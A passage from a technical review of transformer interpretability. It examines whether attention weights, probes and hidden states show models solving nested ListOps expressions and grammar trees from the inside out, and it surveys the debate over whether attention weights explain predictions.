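]                           4
```

The median of 1 and 7 is their average, 4. The outer sum is 4 + 5 + 8 + 0 + 7, or 24, whose last digit is 4.

The best match for an argument in this expression is not always the nearest operator. The 7 in the first MED list has both MAX and MIN between it and its own operator, so the hidden states have to carry enough information to make those two poor matches. The trace suggests that they do. Head 13 links arguments to their operators throughout, and other heads move values.

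| Step | Head | What the attention pattern shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | The arguments of MAX and of the second MED attend to their operators. So do the 1, 7 and 4 of MIN, whose fourth argument is still missing |
| 1 | 5 | The position of MAX receives the 9 |
| 2 | 7 | The position of the second MED receives an 8 |
| 3 | 13 | A new link appears between MAX and MIN: the result of MAX now counts as an argument of MIN |
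| 6 | 3 | The position of MIN receives the 1 |
| 6 | 13 | The result of MIN and the 7 are both linked to the first MED |
| 7 | 3, 5 | The position of the first MED receives the 1 and the 7 |

The attention barely changes after eight or nine steps. The model solves a list once its arguments are ready. It processes the second MED list and MAX in parallel, even though the MED list is only one level below the outer sum and MAX is three levels below it.

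The MIN list provides a small test of inner-first reduction that Csordás and colleagues do not point out. Its plain digits are 1, 7 and 4, so its value is 1 unless the MAX list evaluates to 0, which the nonzero digits in the MAX list rule out. A model that used this shortcut could arrive at 1 immediately. In the trace, the 1 reaches the position of MIN only at step 6, three steps after the result of MAX has become an argument, as inner-first reduction predicts.

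The gates also open from the inside out, first at the two lists that are ready and then at the operations above them. They are better evidence than attention weights because a closed gate guarantees that a hidden state has not changed, which is much more than a low attention weight guarantees.

The trace still has gaps. Attention shows the 1 and the 7 arriving at the first MED, but the 4 comes from the feed-forward network, which the heatmaps don't show. The MAX step is easy, as Csordás and colleagues note, because 9 is the maximum of any list that contains it, so the head doesn't need to compare it with the other numbers. They also focused on those of the 16 heads that seemed to take part in the main computation, and did not switch any of them off to confirm their roles.

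### Accuracy on deeper expressions

A model that repeats the same step for every level should handle more levels than it was trained on, if it can run for long enough. The table shows the share of correct answers at the training depths and on deeper test expressions, averaged over five training runs with a million expressions each.

| Model | Depths 1–5 | Depths 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.99 | 0.71 |
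| Plain transformer | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Transformer with relative positions | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Transformer with copy gate and flexible positions | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Neural Data Router | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Relative positions encode how far apart two tokens are instead of where each one is in the sequence. The model in the fourth row can use either kind of position and has the copy gate, but it keeps the usual softmax.

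The models had nearly the same accuracy on the depths they were trained on. The difference on deeper expressions fits the trace well, but the models differed in more than the gate and the attention. The gated models had 20 layers and the plain transformers had 6. Csordás and colleagues explain that they could not get ungated transformers of comparable size to perform well even on the training depths, so the gate may help partly by making a deep network trainable.

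A separate experiment tested how much the number of layers matters, using a task in which the model applies a chain of lookup functions to a symbol. Training used chains of up to five functions, and testing used nine or ten. A Neural Data Router with 6 layers scored at least 0.96 within the training range but no more than 0.22 on the longer chains. With 14 layers, it scored 1.00 on both. So even an architecture designed for step-by-step work can be accurate on chains of familiar length without having learned a procedure that extends to longer ones.

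### Counting brackets to find the deepest list

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that each pass through its single layer solves the deepest remaining parts of an expression. They proved that the transformer always reaches the right answer. The version for Boolean expressions has 280 parameters. Its inputs combine 1 (true), 0 (false), brackets and the operators ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ~ (not), as in `((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (~ 0))`.

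Each pass begins by working out how deep every token is. An opening bracket counts as +1, a closing bracket as −1 and anything else as 0. The model adds these numbers up from the left, and does the same from the right with the signs reversed. It takes the larger of the two totals at each position and marks the positions where this reaches its maximum. The marks form the reduction mask:

```
token            (  (  1  ∨  0  )  ∧  (  ~  0  )  )
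from the left    1  2  2  2  2  1  1  2  2  2  1  0
from the right   0  1  2  2  2  2  1  1  2  2  2  1
larger total     1  2  2  2  2  2  1  2  2  2  2  1
mask             0  1  1  1  1  1  0  1  1  1  1  0
```

The count from the left has already dropped at a closing bracket, and the count from the right has not yet risen at an opening one. Taking the larger of the two keeps both brackets in the mask.

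Each unbroken run of 1s is one expression that the model can solve now. Here the runs are `(1 ∨ 0)` and `(~ 0)`. Attention then operates within each run separately. The query and key matrices contain only 0s and 1s, and they allow an operator to read its operands and itself. There is no softmax, so the head adds up vectors without averaging them:

$$H = QK^\top X,$$

where each row of *X* is a token's vector. At the position of ∨, the sum records one 1, one 0 and one ∨. A feed-forward network acts as a lookup table from such counts to values. The table needs just eight entries: three combinations of operands for each of ∧ and ∨, and two for ~.

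A final step writes the results into the expression and leaves everything outside the mask as it was:

$$X^{(t+1)} = (1 - P^{(t)}) \odot X^{(t)} + P^{(t)} \odot Y^{(t)}$$

Here *P* is the mask and *Y* is the output of the lookup. The operator's position now holds the value of its expression, and the other positions in the run become blank. In the example, both inner expressions give 1. The second pass solves 1 ∧ 1, no brackets remain, and the model stops.

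The proof is by induction. Ito and colleagues first show that one pass replaces every deepest expression with its correct value and changes nothing else, so the whole expression keeps its value and its depth falls by one. An expression of depth *d* therefore has depth *d* − *t* after *t* passes, and only the answer is left after *d* passes.

Both this model and the Neural Data Router reduce expressions from the inside out, but on different schedules. Under Ito and colleagues' rule, the expression traced earlier would take four passes, solving MAX first, then MIN, then both medians together, and finally the sum. The second MED list would not be solved until the third pass, even though its arguments are plain digits. An attention pattern that shows a ready list left unsolved is therefore not evidence against reduction from the inside out.

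### Can a model learn this by itself?

Ito and colleagues also trained the design from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2. The ListOps version, with 4,416 parameters, reached an exact solution in nine of ten runs. They tested it on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, some with more than 41,000 tokens, and it answered all of them correctly.

The trained models recovered the bracket-counting weights exactly, but their query and key matrices often differed from the hand-made ones. Several attention settings can evidently implement the same procedure, so it is risky to infer a procedure by checking whether attention matches one expected form.

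Ito and colleagues gave the model a good deal of help in training. They set the number of passes to the depth of each expression, and the target required the answer at the outermost operator and blanks everywhere else, just as the reduction would leave them. They also restricted the task to lists of at most three arguments and added a blank after every closing bracket so that the mask would not merge neighbouring lists. Attention only counts the tokens in a list and discards their order, so it could not solve the FIRST and LAST lists from the BERT experiment.

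The most important restriction is that the input must be fully bracketed. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their model "counts brackets rather than inferring the structure". Nested lists meet this condition, but ordinary language and the bracketless grammars that Allen-Zhu and Li studied do not.

### Recursive arithmetic

Inner-first processing also appears in a task where equations define the dependencies. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a list of equations such as $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, with all values taken modulo 23. The values of some variables are given, and the model has to work out the rest. It applies the same two-layer block repeatedly, and each round should solve the variables whose inputs became available in the round before.

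For an equation that adds three variables, heads in the first of the two layers copy the variables' names to the position of the result. Heads in the second layer use these names to find the earlier equations where the variables received their values, and retrieve those values. The feed-forward network then adds them modulo 23.

Besides examining attention weights, Altabaa and colleagues appended a test equation to the input, changed one variable's name or value at a time, and measured how much each head's output varied. A head that responds only to the first variable's name is a good candidate for copying that name. The model they analysed was trained on problems with at most 32 variables and completely solved 99.98% of test problems, which had up to 128.

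However, the inside-out order came from the training method. At round *t*, the training loss penalised errors on every variable that should be solvable within *t* rounds. The analysis explains how the model carries out the procedure it was taught, but doesn't test whether a model trained only on final answers would find the same procedure.

### An order that appears in the output

Researchers can observe the order in which a masked diffusion model solves an expression without looking at its attention. The model starts with every position of its answer hidden and can fill the positions in any order. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained an eight-layer masked diffusion model on ListOps expressions of depth 1 to 5. Its answer lists the value of every operation, including the inner ones. For a modular sum of `[MAX [MIN 2 5] 7]` and `[MIN 3 8]`, the correct output is 2, 7, 3,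 0.

By default, the model fills in the position where it is most confident. It could safely write the 7 before the 2, because the smaller of 2 and 5 cannot exceed 7. Kim and No compared this default with a forced order, where the model must write every inner value before the value that depends on it. With standard training, both orders gave 0.996 accuracy at depth 5 and 0.330 at depth 6, counting an answer as correct only if every value was right. Two other training methods gave lower accuracy at these depths, and the forced order did not consistently help them either.

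The order can matter a great deal in other tasks. When one of their models had to add 32-digit numbers starting from the units, its accuracy on sums with the longest runs of carries rose from 0.908 to 1.000. Writing the inner values first brought no such benefit on ListOps.

This result is weaker evidence about the internal procedure than it seems, because the model runs the expression through all eight layers before filling in each position and may work out inner values there without writing them down. A model that writes the 7 first could still have computed the 2. Kim and No also do not report which order their model used on ListOps when the order was not fixed.

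### From special designs to ordinary transformers

The only direct sign that an ordinary transformer works from the inside out is a remark by Csordás and colleagues. They partly found the Neural Data Router's attention patterns in their baseline with relative positions, "at least on some inspected examples". They suggest that this explains the baseline's fairly high accuracy, but they do not report how many examples showed the pattern or check whether it is missing on the expressions the baseline gets wrong.

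That baseline probably has too few layers to work exactly as the Neural Data Router does. The Neural Data Router uses about two layers per operation, one to link the arguments to the operator and one to write the result. At that rate, six layers would cover three levels of nesting, yet the baseline scored 0.98 on expressions with up to five. It must either handle some levels in fewer layers or get some of its answers in another way.

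Ito and colleagues tested whether shared layers and full bracketing are enough by themselves. They trained standard transformers with shared layers and softmax attention on the same shallow expressions, and gave them the correct number of passes at test time. On ListOps, the runs that learned the training depths scored 0.97 or more at depth 2, about 0.4 at depth 3 and roughly chance at depth 10, so they had not learned a step they could repeat. Most runs had not fully learned the training depths in the allotted time, so longer training might improve the results.

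Transformers can therefore solve nested expressions from the inside out, and their attention can be quite readable when the architecture or the training favours that procedure. BERT's architecture and training don't. Its 12 layers have separate weights, so it would have to learn to solve a MAX list again in each layer where one might be ready to solve, and it was fine-tuned only to predict the final digit. It may still solve shallow expressions from the inside out, but showing that would require evidence from BERT itself.

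## Can a tree be recovered from attention by measurement instead of by eye?

A heatmap shows one input, and whoever chose it may have picked a clear one. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance which tree a model's internals should reflect, then measuring over many inputs how well the internals predict it. Attention weights alone are enough for very simple trees, but hidden states give better evidence for large ones. One model represented large trees well even though its attention weights were the same for every input.

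### Scoring attention against a known tree

*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, a method for tasks whose correct solution forms a tree. It tests whether the attention weights contain enough information to rebuild that tree. In the main experiment, GPT-2 receives 16 numbers in random order and has to output the k-th smallest. The tree consists of the k smallest numbers, with the answer as its root. If k is 3 and the three smallest numbers are 4, 7 and 12, 12 is the root, at height 1, and 4 and 7 are below it, at height 0.

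GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a 16-token input produces 36,864 attention weights, too many for a simple classifier. Hou and colleagues keep only the weights from the last token, because a decoder predicts the next token from that position. They average these weights over the heads in each layer, which leaves 12 weights for each number, one per layer.

A nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the labelled examples with the most similar attention weights and copies their label. It first separates the numbers that belong to the tree from those that don't, then assigns a height to the ones that do. The classifier has no parameters to train, which limits how much of the task it can learn by itself.

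Hou and colleagues grade both steps with macro F1. The F1 of a class combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. They compare the result with the same measurement on a randomly initialised model:

$$S = \frac{F_1(\text{model}) - F_1(\text{random})}{1 - F_1(\text{random})}$$

A score of 0 means that the model's attention is no more informative than a random network's, and a score of 1 means that the classifier makes no mistakes. For k = 2, the values in percent are:

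| GPT-2 | F1, finding the numbers | Score | F1, height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.60 | 0 | 73.18 | 0 |
| Before fine-tuning | 51.61 | 5.88 | 78.72 | 20.65 |
| After fine-tuning | 96.77 | 93.71 | 99.47 | 98.05 |

The random network can reach 73.18 for height because its attention still depends on which number each token stands for, and a number's value gives some information about its rank. If the 16 numbers are drawn uniformly from a wide range, a good guess based on value alone can tell the smallest from the second smallest about 69% of the time. Without the random baseline, the score of 78.72 before fine-tuning would look like evidence of a tree in a model that answers none of the questions correctly.

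Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each k from 1 to 8, and every model's accuracy was above 91%. The score for finding the numbers stayed above 76, and the score for height stayed above 88.

They also ran the probe on the first layer alone, then on the first two, and so on up to all 12. The score for finding the k smallest numbers was high after a few layers, but the score for height stayed low until layer 10. This suggests that the model first narrows the list down and then picks the answer. Results from a harder version with 64 numbers fit this account. As k rose to 32, accuracy fell to about 15%. The height score dropped to zero at a k of around 20, while the score for finding the k smallest numbers stayed above 30.

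The early step is more informative than the later one. The answer is always one of the input numbers, as in the BERT experiment with FIRST and LAST, so any method that ends by copying it would probably attend to it in the last layers. Attention to the other k − 1 numbers is harder to explain without something like the early step.

### What the pruning test shows

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Hou and colleagues also removed heads. For each head, they measured the entropy of its average attention over the numbers ranked by size (size entropy) and over positions in the list (position entropy). Low entropy means that the head concentrates on certain ranks or positions. Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy, about 14 of the 144, caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy had little effect.

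The test indicates that the model needs heads that respond to size and can do without heads that respond only to position. This is weaker than their conclusion that the model reasons by following the tree. Because the correct answer depends on the numbers' sizes and not their places, a model that counted, for each number, how many others were smaller would show the same pattern. The removed heads may also include late ones that copy out the answer, which the model would need however it had found that answer.

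More specifically, the two-step account predicts that if someone removed only the late heads that pick out the answer, the model's wrong answers would still come from the k smallest numbers. Hou and colleagues report how often the pruned models were right, but not which wrong numbers they gave.

### Shallow trees and several valid orders

The tree for the k-th smallest number has a depth of at most 1, so no intermediate result feeds into another, and the probe can't show whether GPT-2 would solve a nested expression from the inside out. Keeping only the last token's attention could also miss much of the computation in a nested expression, which would happen between other positions, for instance when the result of a MAX list is passed to the MIN list around it.

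Deeper problems can have more than one valid reasoning tree, so a low score against one tree may simply mean that the model follows another. Hou and colleagues met this difficulty when they tested LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in simple English. In one problem, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white, and the model has to judge whether Erin is white. It could first derive that Erin is rough, or it could first combine the two rules into "cold people are white" and then apply this to Erin. Hou and colleagues could not tell which order the model used, so they kept only problems of depth 0 or 1.

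The experiments did include trees of depth 2 from ARC, a set of school science questions. The score for finding the relevant statements was 96.49 and the score for their heights was 53.40, but LLaMA answered only 55.41% of these questions correctly. Its attention could evidently pick out the relevant statements even when its answer was wrong. On ProofWriter, accuracy across random samples of problems correlated more strongly with the height score (0.71) than with the score for finding the statements (0.27).

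### Subtracting the effect of distance

Allen-Zhu and Li worked with much deeper trees, generated by bracketless grammars that apply six rounds of rules. They trained GPT-2-sized models on 4.9 billion symbols without showing them the hidden symbols.

They found that the weight one token gives another depends mostly on how far apart the two are. This complicates any search for a tree, because neighbouring groups are close together. A head that simply prefers nearby tokens would seem to connect neighbouring groups. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compute each head's average weight at every distance and subtract it:

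$$B_{j \to i} = A_{j \to i} - \overline{A}_{j-i}$$

Here $A_{j \to i}$ is the weight that position *j* gives to position *i* in one string, and $\overline{A}_{j-i}$ is the head's average weight at that distance over many strings. If a head gives the token ten places back a weight of 0.04 on average but 0.10 in one string, the remainder is 0.06.

The remainders are largest at the ends of groups. In the example grammar from earlier, where a 9 can become 1 1 and an 8 can become 3 1 1, hidden symbol 12 can become 9 8:

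```
position            1 2   3 4 5
digit               1 1   3 1 1
lowest groups        9      8
group above them        12
```

Group 9 ends at position 2, and groups 8 and 12 both end at position 5. These positions are boundaries, so the weight that position 5 gives to position 2 is an example of boundary-to-boundary attention. Allen-Zhu and Li found that tokens give extra weight to boundaries, and that this extra weight drops sharply even one position away from a boundary. It is greater when the reading token is itself a boundary, and greatest for the nearest boundary, with distance counted in groups instead of tokens. These results are averages over many strings, so they don't show that the model groups any particular string correctly.

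### Reading hidden symbols from hidden states

For hidden states, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the vectors. For each digit, the probe has to name the hidden symbol above it at each level of the tree. It can combine hidden states from the whole string, but the weights for combining them depend only on position, so the probe can't do the parsing itself. On the hardest grammar, the probes named this percentage of symbols correctly:

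| Model | Lowest level | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Level below the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The random network does surprisingly well just below the root, probably because the grammar makes the symbols there easy to guess. Three of the root's four rules begin with the same symbol, so a probe given only the position can often predict that symbol. If we normalise accuracy as Hou and colleagues normalise F1, the standard GPT covers 55% of the distance between the random network and perfect accuracy at this level, and the version with relative positions covers 79%.

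DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, covers only 28%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that encoders of this type learn the deep structure less well, and attribute this to the training task. To fill in a masked symbol, a model may need only the 20 or so symbols around it and can rely on local patterns. But DeBERTa did better than the standard GPT at the second and third levels, so it is weaker only at the levels near the root.

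Zhao and colleagues (2023), cited in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), did detect parsing information in trained BERT-like models, and showed how such a model could approximate a standard parsing algorithm. The results don't necessarily conflict, because work of this kind has mostly used natural-language grammars, whose sentences are much shorter. We can't infer much from either result about BERT on nested lists, where fine-tuning required an answer that depends on the whole expression.

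In the GPT models, the hidden state at or right beside the end of a group was enough to identify the group's symbol. Symbols nearer the root became readable only in later layers.

### The case for dynamic programming

Dynamic programming needs somewhere to store partial results and a way to combine them. In the example above, a program can enter 12 for the whole string once it has 9 for the first two digits and 8 for the other three. The probes find information about the 9 near position 2 and about the 8 near position 5. To combine them, the model has to read position 2 from position 5, and boundary-to-boundary attention does this. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that generating a string also needs a second table, which records the symbols that can come next. Filling it in requires reading the nearest boundary at a different level, and they found extra attention weight there too.

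They are cautious about what this establishes, because a program can fill in the same table in an enormous number of orders, and they consider it nearly impossible to say which order a transformer has learned. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) goes further, citing the probes as showing that transformers simulate a dynamic program.

The evidence seems too thin to show that the model uses dynamic programming, because the probes test only for symbols in the correct tree. Dynamic programming also records groupings that turn out to be wrong, such as a 9 for the last two digits of the example. A probe that found these groupings would help distinguish dynamic programming from a method that finds the correct grouping directly.

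### A model whose attention never changes

In the same study, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT variant that poses the most difficult problem for reading the tree from attention. Eight heads in each layer take plain averages over windows of fixed length. The first head covers 1 token, the next 3, then 7, and so on up to 255. The weights are the same for every string, so subtracting the average at each distance would leave almost nothing. This model therefore cannot have boundary-to-boundary attention.

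The fixed model still learned the grammars better than the standard GPT with absolute positions. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far each model's next-symbol probabilities were from the true ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The fixed model was closer on all seven grammars, and on the hardest it scored 0.00112, compared with 0.00455 for the standard GPT. Its hidden states also contained more of the tree. Just below the root, the probe predicted 93.5% of the symbols correctly, compared with 85.9% for the standard GPT.

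The fixed model had wider hidden states (1,024 numbers instead of 768), and Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once. Width probably doesn't explain the result, though, because another variant, whose learned weights depended only on distance, scored 0.00093. Attention that responds to content does help, since the version with relative positions reached 0.00043.

So boundary-to-boundary attention may help a model that has it, but a model can represent the tree without it. In the fixed model, the feedforward networks must pick out the relevant parts of the averages. The same division of labour appears on a much simpler task in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026). Each of its 45 models has one working attention layer, with a pattern fixed by position, and the model's belief about an unseen cause appears in the hidden state right after that layer.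 There is also a proof that uniform attention is enough for Dyck languages.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* proves a related result for grammars without recursion. It builds a transformer with one attention layer per grammar level and, in each layer, one head per possible tree shape. Each head has the group boundaries for its shape built in, so its attention weights depend only on position, and the feedforward network looks up which hidden symbol the gathered symbols form. Further feedforward layers compute which symbols can come next.

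The theorem requires all the rules for a given symbol to have the same length, so it doesn't cover the grammar above, where 9 can become either 1 1 or 1 2 1. And it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

### When the shape of the tree varies

Dedicating one attention head to each tree shape soon becomes impractical. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, counted 1,872 possible shapes for trees with only three levels of rules and two or three branches at each node. A model trained on such trees has to work out where the groups end.

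Parley compared GPT-2-style models trained on these varied trees with models trained only on trees that branch three ways everywhere. It tested both on predicting the last symbol of the same set of strings, all with three-way branching. Only about one in 8,000 strings in the varied training data is of this kind.

When the tree had a fixed shape, three layers were enough, and each layer added one level of rules. A linear probe after the first layer predicted the last symbol as accurately as the lowest level of rules allows. Probes after the second and third layers did the same for the lowest two and three levels.

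Parley could not get a 3-layer model to reach the best possible predictions on trees of varied shapes, but models with 6 and 12 layers succeeded. In both, the hidden symbol nearest the root became readable around the middle of the network, and the second half gradually improved the prediction. Parley interprets this as the two passes of the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that first builds up possible groups from the symbols and then uses the wider context to correct them.

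In Parley's models, the same information appeared around layer 3 or layer 6, depending on how many layers the model had. The division of work between layers also changed with the training data, even though the test strings were the same. These results are a reason to doubt that numbered layers have fixed jobs, such as those the reading of BERT assigned to layers 6 and 10. However, Parley used probes and did not alter the hidden states, so the experiment shows where information is available but not whether later layers rely on it.

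### Mining patterns without a tree

The probes and the boundary measurements all need the correct tree in advance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring shapes without one. They collected attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, as the models completed Java programs. They treated the patterns as images and trained a vision model on 72 million of them to fill in missing patches. They then used the vision model's internal representations to cluster the patterns.

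Some clusters contained square blocks, a little like those in the BERT heatmap for layer 6. When Katzy and colleagues gave StarCoder2 random tokens as a control, the squares disappeared, but one pattern of diagonal lines remained. That pattern is therefore poor evidence that a head is responding to the structure of a program.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that the squares may indicate meaningful computation. But the random-token control doesn't link the squares to nesting, because random tokens remove repeated names and ordinary word order as well as matching brackets. A closer test would keep the same tokens and move only the brackets. The researchers also judged the shapes in the clusters by eye, and two kinds of square that looked similar to them ended up in different clusters.

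They then tested whether the patterns could predict if StarCoder2 would complete the code correctly. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A classifier given only the cluster of each head's pattern reached 55% to 70%, depending on the task, and was most accurate for predicting the end of a line.

When Katzy and colleagues switched off a small number of the heads that mattered most to the classifier, StarCoder2's accuracy at line endings rose, by up to 271 correct predictions in 2,000. It rose whether the heads' patterns had indicated a wrong answer or a right one. So a pattern can indicate a correct answer even when the model does better without the head that produces it. When several hundred of these heads were switched off, the model made no correct predictions.

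## Does a large attention weight mean that a token matters?

A large attention weight does not reliably mean that a token matters. It means that a head takes much of its average from one position. The effect on the answer also depends on the vector at that position and on what the rest of the network does with the average. Researchers began to test the link between weight and influence in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks, which use attention differently from BERT.

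### Changing the weights of a trained network

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks in which a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

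They compared the weights with two such measures: the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The weights and gradients agreed at only 0.37 on average for film reviews, and at about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised agreement to about 0.65 for both.

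They then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

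When the network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis. The nested lists on which Ballout and colleagues trained BERT are more like these notes than like film reviews, because one digit can determine the answer to a list, while a negative review usually contains many negative words. The shuffling results may therefore overstate the problem for such tasks.

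In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. For their main type of network, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the class of 84% to 90% of the texts in each dataset. In the remaining texts, removing the largest weight changed the class more often than removing a random one did.

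Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one after another until the predicted class changed. If the largest weights mark the most important inputs, removing them first should change the class soonest. But in every network with an encoder, removing weights in order of gradient changed the class sooner than removing them in order of size for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the other way around. They note that redundancy is part of the reason the class can stay the same after many removals, since several sentences may each reveal that a question is about sport.

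### Training a network to attend elsewhere

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the invented weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without requiring that a trained network be able to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

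They therefore trained a complete second network to imitate the first network's predictions while using different weights. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures how far apart the two predictions are, the second measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and λ sets the balance. On film reviews, the second network matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902) with clearly different weights. Their average divergence was 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Such networks do exist, then, although their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

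Another of their tests favours attention. They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it classified the texts using those weights.

| Weights given to the simpler network | F1, diabetes notes | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
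| From the original BiLSTM network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently identify words that help predict the label. But the original network may not have relied on those words, so the test is stronger evidence about the texts than about the network's computation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also found tasks on which attention was unnecessary. When all words were given equal weights, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped such datasets from the later tests, since a component that the network doesn't need can't explain much about a prediction.

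"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes the computation that produced the output. It advises caution to anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. Ballout and colleagues cite it as a claimed disproof of Jain and Wallace, which makes it sound more reassuring about attention weights than it is. They conclude that BERT solves inner lists first, which is a claim about the computation and therefore needs a faithful explanation.

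Later work suggests that whether training can produce different attention weights depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same adversarial training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it failed to produce different weights on either task.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

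All three 2019 papers tested a single set of weights close to the output. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate that followed and lists the architecture in each study. Of the 22 studies with a named architecture, only nine included a transformer.

The review describes evidence both for and against treating attention weights as a measure of importance. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that changing the learned weights did little harm in recurrent networks that classify a single text, but considerable harm in self-attention networks. This makes sense because attention is the only way a transformer moves information between positions. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), however, trained several kinds of model, including BERT, on gender-biased data and penalised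 attention to gendered words. The models still used those words, but their attention maps no longer showed it.

A transformer can depend heavily on attention as a whole even when a given weight in one of its heads has little effect. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, Singh (2026) treats visible weights as one kind of evidence among several, arguing that they do not reliably identify a model's algorithm by themselves.

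### Long and short value vectors

A head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this explicit by rewriting the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O.$$

The matrix $W^V$ and the vector $b^V$ turn $x_j$, the hidden state at position *j*, into a value vector. The matrix $W^O$ then converts that vector to the width of a hidden state, which gives $f(x_j)$. Position *j* contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, so Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of that product instead of the weight alone.

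In BERT's most variable head, the length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 across 992 Wikipedia passages, so the contributions of two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in size. In an average head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, which would seldom offset a large difference in weight.

The special tokens were the main exception. They received very large weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero.

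Kobayashi and colleagues also used each measure to match German words with English ones in a translation model, and vector lengths came closer than attention weights to the matches that people had marked. But length is only a partial measure of influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long vector has little effect if later layers don't use its direction.

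Different rows of weights can also produce exactly the same output, and measuring lengths doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the value vectors of the digits 3, 5 and 7 are the numbers 3, 5 and 7. A head outputs 5 if it puts all its weight on the 5, or if it puts half on the 3 and half on the 7. The rest of the model receives the same output from the head in both cases, although the two heatmaps have no bright cell in common.

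Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternative weights always exist when the input is longer than the head's vectors. In BERT these vectors have 64 entries, so the result covers the expressions of 200 to 400 tokens on which Ballout and colleagues trained their model, but not necessarily their heatmap example of about 40 tokens. Even where alternative weights exist, the model's queries and keys may be unable to produce them, as in the dispute over recurrent networks.

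### Mixed hidden states

Even when an attention weight has a large effect, we may not be able to tell which input token mattered, because hidden states in later layers mix information from different tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to trace BERT's hidden states back to the input and found heavy mixing, although each position keeps some information about its original token.

The earlier experiments on recurrent networks had already shown the effect of mixing. Jain and Wallace found the contrast between a BiLSTM and a word-by-word encoder, and Serrano and Smith compared encoders that used different amounts of context. When each word's vector could draw on the whole text, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the attention weights before the predicted class changed. They had to remove far fewer when it could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and fewer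 still when it had no context.

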